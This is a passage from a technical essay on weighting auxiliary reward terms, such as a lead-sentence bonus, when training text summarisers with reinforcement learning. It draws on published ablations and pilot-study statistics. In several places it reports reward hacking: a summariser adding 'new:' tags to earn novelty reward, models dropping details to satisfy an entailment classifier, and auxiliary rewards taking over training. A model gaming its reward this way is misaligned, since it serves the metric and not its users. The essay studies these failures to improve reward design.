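where $k$ is the number of updates so far. While the bonus lasts, it can change the best summary in the same way as a fixed bonus of its current size. From update $K$ onwards, the program trains on the main reward alone. *MaxIM* uses a schedule of this general kind.

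Fading also appears in shaping theory. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) introduced PIES, which gradually reduces the extra reward to zero. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the same researchers showed that an earlier method for turning arbitrary advice into a changing potential could alter the best policy after all. Fading avoids that problem because no extra reward is left to cancel at the end.

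That guarantee concerns the reward, and the policy may take a long time to catch up. Suppose that when the bonus reaches zero, 95% of the summaries of an article include its opening sentence. About a third of groups of eight samples will contain at least one summary without it, so training can still compare the two kinds. At 99.9%, fewer than one group in a hundred will contain such a summary, and there is almost no chance that training will correct the policy, even though leaving the sentence out would be better. The bonus should therefore end while the policy still produces both kinds. If the designer resets the KL penalty's reference model during the fade, the penalty will hold the policy near its biased state.

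Early guidance can also have no lasting effect, as happened when Grenander and colleagues trained BANDITSUM on shuffled articles before normal ones. They changed the data rather than the reward, but the effect of a bonus that is phased out during training could disappear in the same way.

### Gate the credit

A gate restricts the bonus to summaries that meet a condition. A designer might give the lead bonus only to summaries whose main reward is at least some minimum $m$. The bonus can still change the ranking of summaries above the minimum, but if the summary with the highest main reward passes the gate, the top-ranked summary's main reward can be at most $M_{\text{best}}-m$ lower, however large the bonus. In the earlier example, a gate at 0.42 would deny A its bonus and keep B ranked first. Because ROUGE varies so much between articles, a single minimum would be too strict for some and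 useless for others. A minimum set slightly below the best score in each group of samples would adapt to the article.

A gate can also reduce the main reward itself. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, used one to train a model that transcribes images of document pages. Their reward has 34 components with hand-tuned weights. When a transcription is too short, a gate multiplies its content scores by a factor that depends on

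$$\rho=\frac{n+250}{n^*}$$

where $n$ is the length of the output in characters and $n^*$ that of the reference. The factor is 1 if $\rho$ is at least 0.6 and falls steadily to 0.3 as $\rho$ drops to 0.2. For a page of 2,000 characters, an output of 1,000 keeps its full credit and one of 400 keeps about 52%.

They use both a penalty and a gate for outputs that are too long, but only the gate for short ones, because a penalty could give an empty output a higher reward than a half-finished page. They don't work through an example, but a penalty can push the half-finished page's total below zero, while an empty page may avoid some of the other penalties, such as the one for repeated text. The gate alone can't turn a positive score negative, because it only multiplies the score by 0.3.

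Similarly, a summary that consists only of the opening sentence receives a fixed lead bonus in full. If a gate instead withholds 10% of the main reward from summaries with no lead sentence, a poor summary gains little by including one. The gate can still change which summary scores highest, since a main reward of 0.44 without a lead sentence becomes 0.396, which is below 0.40 with one.

Rangapur and colleagues test every component on made-up answers before training. In one test, a component returned a middling score when it had nothing to compare, which gave an empty answer a quarter of the total reward. A lead bonus based on the share of a summary's sentences that come from the opening needs the same test, because that share is zero divided by zero for an empty summary.

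Penalties can also become too strong if the program normalises each reward separately. When Rangapur and colleagues tried this, the model removed formatting to avoid the formatting penalty, and its overall score fell. They explain that most of their penalties are zero unless something goes wrong, and that normalising gives these penalties as much influence as the scores they are meant to protect. A lead bonus that is rarely awarded has the same problem under GDPO.

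### Use a constraint

A constraint excludes summaries instead of changing their reward. REAPER could exceed the length limit and received −1 for doing so. Henß and colleagues offered their program only sentences that still fitted, so it couldn't exceed the limit and needed no penalty. For lead sentences, a designer could require at least one in every summary, or allow at most two. The main reward alone then ranks the summaries that obey the rule, even if a better summary breaks it. A strict rule therefore suits a fixed requirement of the readers, but it is too rigid as a hint because it also applies to an article that opens with an anecdote.

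A looser constraint sets a target for the average, such as including the opening sentence in 60% of summaries. The training program raises $b$ slightly when the share is below the target and lowers it slightly when the share is above. If the probability of including the sentence were 50% for every article without a bonus, the odds of including it would have to rise by a factor of 1.5. With a KL penalty, that takes a bonus of $\beta\log 1.5$, or about $0.41\beta$.

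This is still a bonus and can change which summary scores highest. But the designer chooses a share of summaries, which is easier to judge than an amount of reward, and can compare it with the share in human-written summaries. The bonus may need to be negative. BANDITSUM took far more of its sentences from the opening than the best extracts did, so a target based on those extracts would penalise lead sentences. Reaching the target wouldn't guarantee better summaries.

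## Learn from what added reward terms did in published summarisers

Nobody appears to have published results for the same RL summariser trained with and without a lead-sentence bonus. But researchers have added many other terms to the reward, and some compared versions with and without the added term. Their results give a rough idea of how large a term can be before it dominates the reward, and of what it tends to make worse.

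### Coherence

Sentences that an extractive summariser picks separately may not fit together. Wu and Hu (2018), in *Learning to Extract Coherent Summary via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a summary that opens with "That's according to one researcher", so "that" has nothing to refer to. They added a coherence term to the reward of RNES, a sequential summariser that Grenander and colleagues later used in their work on lead bias.

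Wu and Hu first trained a separate network to score how well one sentence follows another, on a scale from −1 to 1. Given the true next sentence and a wrong one, it scored the true one higher 71.3% of the time. They then kept this network fixed and trained the summariser on

$$R=\text{ROUGE}+\lambda\sum_i \text{Coh}(s_{i-1},s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th sentence of the summary and the ROUGE part is 0.4 times ROUGE-1, plus ROUGE-2, plus 0.5 times ROUGE-L.

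They tried four values of $\lambda$. At 1 and 0.1, ROUGE fell quickly and the program chose runs of consecutive sentences that were coherent but uninformative. At 0.005, the coherence reward dropped to about zero. At 0.01, both parts of the reward rose, so they kept that value.

A weight of 0.1 was too much because it let the coherence term match the ROUGE part of the reward. With the system's final test scores, the ROUGE part comes to about 0.54. Six consecutive sentences that each score 0.9 for coherence would also add 0.54 at $\lambda=0.1$, but only 0.054 at $\lambda=0.01$. The coherence term is a sum, so it grows with every extra sentence that follows smoothly.

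The coherence term lowered ROUGE-1 from 41.25 to 40.95 and ROUGE-2 from 18.87 to 18.63, but neither difference was significant. Three volunteers then ranked the two versions' summaries of 50 articles, with ties allowed. Going by the average ranks, the version without the term came second overall in 49% of comparisons and the version with it in 21%. On informativeness alone, the figures were 18% and 13%, so the volunteers slightly favoured the version with the lower ROUGE. The study is small, but people compared the same program with and without the added term, which few of the other studies did.

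### New wording

The abstractive summarisers of the 2010s mostly copied instead of rephrasing. Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, rewarded runs of three words (trigrams) that did not occur in the article:

$$R=0.9\,\text{ROUGE-L}+0.1\,N\,\frac{\text{summary length}}{\text{reference length}}$$

Here $N$ is the share of the summary's distinct trigrams that are new. The length ratio stops a very short summary from earning a high reward for a few new phrases. But it has no upper limit, so a summary twice as long as the reference earns double for the same share of new trigrams. Kryściński and colleagues gave no reason for choosing 0.9 and 0.1.

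These are the results of their ablation on their validation articles, for the version that also had a built-in language model.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | New trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L only | 41.06 | 16.84 | 38.01 | 19.8% |
| ROUGE-L and novelty | 40.72 | 15.95 | 38.14 | 37.3% |

The share of new trigrams nearly doubled. ROUGE-L, the variant used in the reward, did not fall, but ROUGE-2, which was not in the reward, fell by 0.9 points. Anyone who had looked only at ROUGE-L would have concluded that the new wording did no harm.

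Part of the novelty reward's effect was to reverse a drop in novelty caused by the ROUGE-L reward. Before reinforcement learning, 26.1% of this model's trigrams were new, and training on ROUGE-L alone cut that to 19.8%.

New wording does not necessarily make a summary better. As a check, Kryściński and colleagues inserted random words into the summaries of a model that had no reinforcement learning, which raised its share of new single words from 2.5% to 3.1%. The trained system's example summary includes the phrase "survived with a bullet wound a boston hospital". Two of its three sentences begin with the tag "new:", which is an easy way to add new trigrams without paraphrasing.

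Five people rated 100 of the system's summaries from 1 to 10. Readability averaged 6.35, compared with 6.76 and 6.79 for two earlier systems, while relevance was about the same. The raters did not see summaries from the version trained on ROUGE-L alone, so the lower readability could come from the novelty reward or from another difference between the systems.

### Answering questions

Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, started from the idea that a reader should be able to answer questions about an article from its summary. They made the questions by blanking out a word in each sentence of the human-written summary, and a network tried to fill in the blanks using only the extracted text. Their reward had four parts:

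- the average log-probability of the correct answers
- the share of the reference's words that the summary contained
- a charge for every switch between selecting and skipping words, to discourage fragments
- a charge for straying from a target length of 15% of the article

They fixed the length weight at twice the fragment weight and chose the other two weights by grid search on held-out articles, trying every combination of a few values. Their earlier paper, *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018), used a similar reward and searched over weights of 10, 20 and 50 for the fragment penalty and 5, 6, 7 and 8 for the share of the reference's word pairs that the summary covered.

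Those numbers are hard to reuse because a weight means little without the scale of the term it multiplies, and the paper calls coverage a percentage without making clear whether it runs to 1 or to 100. One extra phrase in the middle of a summary adds two switches, which lower the reward by 20 at a weight of 10. If coverage runs from 0 to 1, even perfect coverage adds at most 8, which can never offset that penalty. If it runs from 0 to 100, four more percentage points of coverage offset the penalty at a weight of 5.

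The 2018 system also had a strong preference for the lead that was not part of its reward. It read only the first 100 words of each article, so it could not select anything later. The 2019 system read 400 words, and its best ROUGE-1 on the CNN articles was 27.4, compared with 31.7 for the 2018 system. The two systems differ in other ways, but Arumae and Liu noted that the larger choice of text made learning harder.

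Neither paper removes the reward terms one at a time. The closest test in the 2018 paper varies the number of questions per article from one to five. More questions did not help, and ROUGE-2 on the validation articles stayed between 10.8 and 11.2. In the 2019 paper, the comparison version without questions did not use reinforcement learning. Its ROUGE-1 on the CNN articles was 16.4, so the gain to 27.4 reflects the combined effect of the whole reward and the change of training method.

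The later paper does include a useful human test. Participants saw an article with the extracted words in bold and answered fill-in-the-blank questions about it. They got 62.3% right with the full system, 53.7% with the version trained without questions, 52.3% with an earlier abstractive system and 87.3% with human-written summaries. Unlike a ROUGE score, this test measures something readers might want a summary for. However, the questions were of the same kind as those in the reward. Each system was also tested on only 20 articles, and these differed between systems, so some of the differences in scores may come from easier articles.

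### Entailment, and an attempt to avoid weights

*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* used one reward for important words and another for entailment (whether a statement follows from a text). Pasunuru and Bansal avoided having to balance the two rewards by switching between them with each small batch of articles.

Alternating between rewards effectively fixes their weights at one to one, so the reward with the larger differences from the baseline still dominates. Suppose a sampled summary scores 0.03 above the baseline on the first reward and 0.20 below it on the second. Training on the first reward pushes the summary's probability up in proportion to 0.03, and training on the second pushes it down in proportion to 0.20. Over many small updates, this is close to training on the plain sum, −0.17, at half the speed.

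Pasunuru and Bansal mixed reinforcement learning with ordinary imitation of the reference summaries, and they also had to set the weight on imitation by hand for each reward. They used 0.0015 for ROUGE, 0.0005 for important words and 0.0001 for entailment.

Their best combination had a ROUGE-1 of 40.43, against 39.99 for training on ROUGE alone. The gain was much larger on DUC2002, a different collection of news articles, where the score rose from 35.97 to 38.95. Training on entailment alone gave an average entailment score of 29.0%, only slightly above the 28.2% from training on ROUGE. The share of new trigrams hardly changed, so there was no sign of extra copying. People also compared 100 summaries from the new system with those from an earlier system that had no reinforcement learning. They preferred the new system's summaries by 55 to 34 for relevance and by 54 to 33 for readability.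 This comparison did not include the version trained on ROUGE alone.

Pasunuru and Bansal measured entailment against the human-written summary, because their classifier worked poorly on whole articles. A true fact from the article could therefore go unrewarded if the human summary had left it out. By 2023 larger classifiers could handle the article itself. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used the log-probability that the article entails the summary as the entire main reward, together with a KL penalty:

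$$R(y)=(1-\alpha)\log p(y)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the classifier's probability of entailment, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_0$ the starting model. With this reward, the exponential formula for ideal training becomes

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,p(y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

The exponent is 9 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 4 when it is 0.2. If two summaries start out equally likely and have entailment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the first ends up 38 times as likely as the second at $\alpha=0.1$ and five times as likely at $\alpha=0.2$.

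Roit and colleagues examined how different KL penalty values affected the trade-off between entailment and ROUGE, then trained a version at each setting. The 0.1 version also sampled its summaries more randomly, so the versions differed in more than the KL penalty. They used XSum, which takes the opening sentences of BBC articles as reference summaries and removes them from the articles. Many references therefore contain facts that the remaining text does not support. Three people judged each of 100 summaries per system.

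| Measure | Starting model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported by the article, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Salient, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
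| Summary words that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

The version with the lowest ROUGE had the best human ratings for support, salience and conciseness. ROUGE was a poor guide here because the reference summaries were poor. People judged only 23.6% of them to be supported by the article.

The summaries did drift. At $\alpha=0.1$ they were 18% shorter and used more of the article's words, though mostly not in long copied passages. Roit and colleagues looked at 60 cases from the $\alpha=0.2$ version in which the classifier's verdict on a summary changed during training. In 27 of them the summary had dropped a detail, which is a safe way to avoid errors. For example, an arrest "on suspicion of manslaughter" became just an arrest. The human ratings suggest that readers did not mind losing this much detail, but a designer who wants such details would consider the loss harmful.

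The same method failed with a much smaller model. At the same settings, a model with 220 million parameters learned to write summaries about half as long as the references, while models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters hardly changed the length of their summaries. A weight that works for one model can therefore be wrong for another.

The classifier also missed many errors. It accepted 94.7% of the summaries from the $\alpha=0.1$ version, but people found only 56.6% fully supported. By majority vote, 39 of the 100 summaries failed, and 28 of those had small additions such as a name, a number or a job title. One called a man the Irish ambassador when the article never gave his job. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, and training cannot remove errors that the reward does not detect.

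### Topics and length

Several of these teams had to correct for length, even though they weren't trying to reward it. Language models have the same problem. In early trials for *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), summaries grew to as much as five times the intended length.

Their main added term concerns topics. A language model with 7 billion parameters lists short topic phrases for each source document and for the summary. The reward compares the two lists by meaning and combines two averages, how well the summary's topics cover the document's and how well the document's topics cover the summary's. A second term rewards a length $L$ close to the target $T$:

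$$R_{\text{len}}=e^{-|L-T|/T}$$

A summary 10% longer than the target gets a reward of 0.90, one twice the target length gets 0.37, and one five times the target length gets 0.02. An empty summary also gets 0.37, so this term needs to be combined with another reward that gives an empty summary little or nothing.

To set the weights, Xu and colleagues measured how much each reward varied on about 5% of the training data and divided each reward by that spread. They then doubled the weight on topics, choosing that factor by performance on held-out data. If the topic reward had a spread of 0.05 and the length reward one of 0.20, the final weights would be 0.89 and 0.11. This is a more systematic starting point than a guess, but the spreads can change during training. Once most summaries are close to the target length, the length reward varies less, so it has less influence if the weights were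 fixed at the start. GDPO avoids this by normalising each reward again in every group.

The team trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters and reports consistent gains over its baselines in both ROUGE and topic alignment. The reward measures something close to topic alignment, so the ROUGE gain in the version trained without a ROUGE reward is better evidence. Every trained version in the comparison included the length term, so the comparison tests the topic term but not the length term.

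Listing five or ten topics per document in the prompt also improved summaries from the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models, without any training. It did not help the 7-billion-parameter model that had produced the topics. As with sentence position, a designer can try supplying a hint as an input before adding a reward term for it.

The formula for the length reward is also worth testing. Fujikoshi and Okadome (KICSS 2025) compared reward functions for teaching language models to follow a length given in the prompt.

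### Learn the reward from people's ratings

Every system described so far relies on a formula or classifier that its designers chose as a stand-in for quality. The main alternative is to learn the whole reward from human judgements. Böhm and colleagues found that ROUGE correlates only weakly with people's ratings of single summaries, so they used the same 2,500 ratings to train a replacement that scores each summary against its article, without a reference summary.

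For each pair of summaries $i$ and $j$ of the same article, the reward model gives scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, and the probability that people prefer $i$ is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the actual ratings. On articles held out from training, the learned reward had a rank correlation of 0.505 with people's ratings, compared with 0.290 for ROUGE-1. Of the summaries it scored as good, people also rated 55.6% as good, compared with 39.2% for ROUGE-1.

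The cleanest test used an abstractive system in which reinforcement learning chooses the sentences and a separate, fixed network rewrites them. Böhm and colleagues replaced its ROUGE reward with the learned reward. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but the average human rating on a scale from 1 to 3 rose from 1.75 to 2.20. The new version was rated higher on 75% of the articles and the old one on 15%. The test used only 20 articles and three raters. The new version also had to stop once a summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference, so the reward was not the only change.

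Their extractive system, a neural-network successor to Ryang and Abekawa's program, added a hand-set bonus of 0.5 to the learned reward for each of an article's first three sentences that it chose. It is therefore another published RL summariser with a separate lead bonus, besides those that inherited the 1/position term. The team chose the size of the bonus in a pilot study, trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 and judging the resulting summaries by eye.

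The preference formula shows roughly how large 0.5 is. If the program used the learned reward on the scale it was trained on, a lead sentence added as much reward as a difference in quality that makes people prefer one summary 62% of the time. Three lead sentences add 1.5, which corresponds to 82%. That is a large bonus for a feature whose effect on quality the human ratings should already reflect.

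Five people gave this system's summaries of 30 articles an average rating of 2.52, against 2.27 for the ROUGE-trained system of Narayan and colleagues. Böhm and colleagues credited the learned reward, but they reported no run without the lead bonus, and the two systems also differ in design. The gain could therefore come from the learned reward, the bonus or the design. The system's ROUGE scores were 39.6, 18.1 and 36.5, close to the 40.1, 17.5 and 36.2 that Grenander and colleagues measured for copying the first three sentences. These scores are consistent with a system that mostly chose opening sentences, though different summaries can get similar scores. Asking the raters to score the first three sentences as a competing summary would have been a simple check, but Böhm and colleagues did not do this.

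A learned reward makes mistakes of its own. People disagreed with this one about nearly half of the summaries it marked as good, and a program trained on it can learn to produce summaries like those. Training too hard on a learned reward can also lead to over-optimisation. Learned rewards may also introduce unplanned preferences, such as one for longer summaries. In a comparison on Reddit posts by Roit and colleagues, summaries from the model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human preferences averaged 37 words, while those from Roit and colleagues' own supervised model averaged 28. The longer summaries scored no higher on the classifier for faithfulness to the source. The systems differed in more than their rewards, so the extra length may have other causes.

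Learning the reward is still a strong option when a designer can collect ratings for the intended readers and genre. A learned reward replaces several guesses about what people value with evidence, and the designer can measure its errors on held-out ratings. Adding a lead bonus afterwards reintroduces one of those guesses.

### What a ROUGE score can hide

ROUGE often fell when designers rewarded something else, but the size of the drop was a poor indicator of whether the summaries got worse for readers. Roit and colleagues' summariser lost 3.5 points of ROUGE-1 but improved on three of the four human measures. Kryściński and colleagues' summariser lost only 0.3 points, but its summaries were less readable than those of the systems they compared it with.

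Rewards for new wording and for entailment also conflict. A novelty reward favours phrases that are not in the source, while the summaries of Roit and colleagues used more of the source's words because they avoided unsupported claims. A designer who adds both rewards has to decide how much paraphrasing readers want, because neither reward measures that.

The evaluations in two of the papers could not have detected a distortion that readers would notice. Arumae and Liu (2018) evaluated their summaries only with ROUGE, including ROUGE-2, which measures shared word pairs, and shared word pairs were also part of the reward. *RewardsOfSum* (Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2021) compared ways of training on a single ROUGE-L reward, with no added term. One method ignored sampled summaries that scored below the baseline, and another moved probability towards the best of two or three candidates.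 ROUGE improved on most of nine collections, but no method was best on all of them. On CNN/Daily Mail, the share of new trigrams rose by up to 13.8 percentage points, although the reward had no term for new wording. Without human readers, Parnell and colleagues could not tell whether this was better paraphrasing or more mistakes.

Their results also show that scores can depend heavily on a weight outside the reward. They mixed reinforcement learning with imitation of the references and tried five weights on imitation, from 0.1 to 0.9, with one run each. When they trained on all the XSum data, ROUGE-1 on the validation articles ranged from 23.0 to 41.6 across these weights. For eight of the nine collections they chose 0.9, the highest weight they tried, so a higher one might have done better.

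Human evaluation helps most when people compare versions of the same system, so the table separates those comparisons from comparisons with other systems. Arrows point from the version without the added or replacement reward to the version with it.

| System | Reward and weight | ROUGE-1 | Rewarded feature | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hu | Coherence, 0.01, chosen from four values | 41.3 → 41.0 | Came second on coherence: 33% → 9% of comparisons | Same system: better overall |
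| Kryściński and colleagues | New trigrams, 0.1, no reason given | 41.1 → 40.7 | New trigrams: 19.8% → 37.3% | Other systems only: less readable |
| Arumae and Liu, 2018 | Questions, word pairs, fragments and length, grid search | 31.7, no version without | No version without | None |
| Arumae and Liu, 2019 | Questions, words, fragments and length, grid search | 16.4 → 27.4 on CNN, with a new training method | Readers' correct answers: 53.7% → 62.3% | Same system, different articles: more informative |
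| *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* | Important words and entailment, alternated | 40.0 → 40.4 | Entailment score, when trained on entailment alone: 28.2% → 29.0% | Another system only: preferred |
| Roit and colleagues | Entailment, 0.9, with 0.1 on the KL penalty | 45.3 → 41.8 | Entailed summaries: 63.9% → 94.7% | Same system: better supported, more salient and more concise |
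| Parnell and colleagues | ROUGE-L only, mixed with imitation | 40.6 → 40.9 on CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE-L: 37.9 → 38.3 | None |
| Böhm and colleagues, abstractive | Learned reward in place of ROUGE | 40.9 → 39.2 | Not reported | Same system: rating 1.75 → 2.20 |
| Böhm and colleagues, extractive | Learned reward plus 0.5 per lead sentence, chosen by eye | 39.6, no version without | Share of lead sentences not reported | Other systems only: higher ratings |

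## Set the size from a pilot study

A designer can choose the size of a bonus from a pilot study, as Böhm and colleagues did. A small pilot can be unreliable because training the same summariser twice with the same bonus gives two different scores. Before comparing bonus sizes, the designer needs to know how much scores vary between runs with the same bonus.

### How much identical runs differ

Ryang and Abekawa published the score of each of their ten runs, which had identical settings and differed only in the random choices made during training. On a scale of 100, the ROUGE-1 scores were 38.53, 38.82, 38.85, 38.87, 38.91, 39.05, 39.19, 39.24, 39.24 and 39.27. Their mean $\bar x$ is 39.00, and their standard deviation is

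$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(x_i-\bar x)^2}=\sqrt{\frac{0.529}{9}}\approx0.243$$

The best run beat the worst by 0.74 points, although nothing about the program had changed.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of this spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.17 to 0.44. A modern summariser may also vary more from run to run. The 2012 program learned from scratch on each of 50 clusters of articles, so good and bad luck partly cancelled out in the average. When one network learns to summarise every article, an unlucky run can affect all the summaries.

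In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained three language models twice at each setting. For a model with 4 billion parameters, two runs with the same settings differed by nearly 8 percentage points on one mathematics test and by less than half a point on another. A designer therefore has to measure the spread between runs for their own summariser and metric.

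### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the designer trains $n$ times with a bonus and $n$ times without, then tests the difference between the averages at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$, the designer needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2s^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per setting. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. With $s$ at 0.243 and $\delta$ at 0.5 points, the formula gives 3.7, so four runs.

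| True difference in ROUGE-1 | Runs per setting | Total for five bonus sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4 | 20 |
| 0.3 points | 11 | 55 |
| 0.2 points | 24 | 120 |
| 0.1 points | 93 | 465 |

Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of runs needed. The auxiliary loss that Grenander and colleagues added to BANDITSUM raised ROUGE by 0.15 points, and reliably detecting a gain of that size at this level of noise would take 42 runs per setting. A significance test across test articles can't replace these repeated runs, because it accounts for chance variation in the choice of articles but not between training runs.

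The formula also treats $s$ as known. A designer who estimates it from the same runs has only about a 68% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 points with four runs per setting, and needs five to reach 80%. If the true spread is 0.44, the top of the interval, the formula gives 13 runs per setting.

### The best setting looks better than it is

A designer who tries five bonus sizes once each will usually pick the one with the highest score. Suppose all five are equally good. Their scores still differ by chance, and the highest of $k$ such averages, each from $n$ runs, exceeds the true score by an expected

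$$c_k\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For five draws it is 1.163, so the best size looks 1.163 × 0.243 = 0.28 points better than it is. Picking five of the ten published runs at random and keeping the best gives a similar advantage, 0.25 points on average.

| Bonus sizes tried | Apparent gain, one run each | Apparent gain, four runs each |
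|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Even if the bonus has no effect, a pilot with five sizes and one run each will show an average gap of 0.56 points between the best and worst, which could easily pass for a real effect. If one of the five sizes is zero, it will score highest only one time in five, so picking the highest-scoring size would mean adopting a useless bonus 80% of the time.

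Searching over several weights at once makes this worse. Three values for each of six weights make 729 combinations, and if all were equally good, the highest-scoring one would look about 0.76 points better than it is.

The remedy is to train again with the winning bonus size and with no bonus, using new random seeds (the numbers that start the program's random choices), and to compare only the new scores, because the winner's luck in the earlier runs doesn't affect them.

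### Faults that more runs do not cure

Repeating a badly designed pilot only makes the designer more confident in the wrong answer.

A pilot shorter than the real run can miss the bonus's later effect. Suppose a bonus raises the odds of including an article's opening sentence by 0.5% with every update, and the summariser starts by including it in 20% of summaries. After 100 updates the share is 29%, which looks harmless, but after 1,000 it is 97%. A bonus that raises the odds by 0.25% per update reaches the same 97% after 2,000 updates. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports this pattern in experiments with a main and an auxiliary reward, where changing the weights moved the point at which the auxiliary reward took over, but not where training ended up. It also reports that the tolerable auxiliary weight varies by prompt and is practically zero for some.

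Some real runs are short enough to pilot at full length. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) uses only 80 steps to train a summariser of a language model's reasoning.

The pilot may also cover only one genre. Ryang and Abekawa tuned and tested on separate articles, but all of them were news. Even within news, the right bonus can differ between sources. Jung and colleagues found article openings useful in Newsroom but hardly better than random sentences in XSum.

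If the pilot's score includes the bonus, a larger bonus raises it automatically. For a summariser that always includes one lead sentence, raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 4 points on a 100-point scale, more than sixteen times the standard deviation across Ryang and Abekawa's runs. Some quality measures also favour openings, but less visibly. SUPERT compares summaries with the early part of each article, so it would be a poor way to evaluate a lead bonus.

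The easiest fault to fix is leaving out a bonus of zero. Böhm and colleagues started at 0.1, so their pilot could show which bonus worked best but not whether any of them was better than no bonus.

### Rewards that fit only one algorithm

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then examined whether a reward that works well with one learning algorithm also works with another.

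Their test used a small simulated world with food in one corner of a grid and water in another. The program can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained a simple learner ten times with each of 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score. They then changed either the learning rate or the discount factor and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlations between the two rankings were between 0.04 and 0.12. Ignoring ties, two rewards kept their order in only 52% to 56% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Across four algorithms, using 107 human-written rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

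Some of this is noise, since averages of ten runs would not produce exactly the same ranking twice even with the same settings. But some differences were far too large to be noise. The researchers took rewards whose results had changed the most and trained with them 1,000 more times. With one of these rewards, the learner avoided hunger on about 94,300 of its 400,000 training steps when the discount factor was 0.8, and on about 12,600 when it was 0.99.

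They also gave 30 people an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and the four numbers. All 30 had training or research experience in reinforcement learning, and 17 were PhD students. Participants tried 4.1 rewards on average. The algorithms could have learned from the true score alone, yet 97% of participants added something to it.

With food and water in opposite corners, the best policy under the reward was not the best under the true score for 53% of the final rewards, compared with only 17% when they were in adjacent corners. A designer who tested only the easy layouts would have missed most of these mistakes, just as a pilot on a single genre can.

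Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms in favour of one that scored 1,031. The 68% is probably somewhat too high. A rejected reward counted as better if it beat the submitted one by only 20,000 steps out of a possible million with any of the three algorithms, so some may have done better by chance.

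The participants' comments suggest why the rewards went wrong. Most (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. A designer who sets a bonus by asking what one lead sentence is worth can make the same mistake, because a summary with three lead sentences receives the bonus three times.

These numbers don't carry over directly to summarising. The study used one tiny world with an exact true score, which no summariser has. Its four numbers made up the whole reward, whereas a lead bonus is a small addition to a fixed main reward, so the ranking of bonus sizes should be more stable. The ranking can still change, though, because the same bonus can have a small or decisive effect depending on the KL penalty. A pilot result therefore holds only for the algorithm, KL penalty and normalisation used in the pilot.

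Booth and colleagues warn that this can also make an ablation misleading. If a designer tunes a bonus with a component in place and then removes the component, the score may fall only because the bonus is no longer well tuned.

### How designers choose weights in 2026

Round numbers are common in recent papers. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025), which trains a summariser on news and legislation, gives every reward a weight of 1.0 in its GRPO runs. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* also uses 1.0 as its penalty for hitting a length cap. *ReSum* gives a reward of 0.05 for a summary that the training program inserts, in addition to its bonus for unprompted summaries.

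Ghosh and colleagues published a full table of their bonuses. Besides correct answers, they reward things like including the required tags, following the expected format and writing code that parses. Adding up the bonuses for each task shows how much reward a wrong answer can get.

| Task | Correct answer | All other bonuses | Largest share of the full reward a wrong answer can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
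| Mathematics | 2.0 | 1.7 | 46% |
| Science questions | 2.0 | 1.5 | 43% |
| Programming | 1.0 | 2.1 | 68% |

Once every output in a group earns these bonuses, they cancel out, but until then they can outweigh correctness in programming. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model did worse on nearly all the programming measures. Ghosh and colleagues first limited training to a few layers, which recovered much of the loss, and then doubled the reward for correct code to 2.0. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 10.13% to 10.35% on one programming test and from 2.83% to 3.18% on another.

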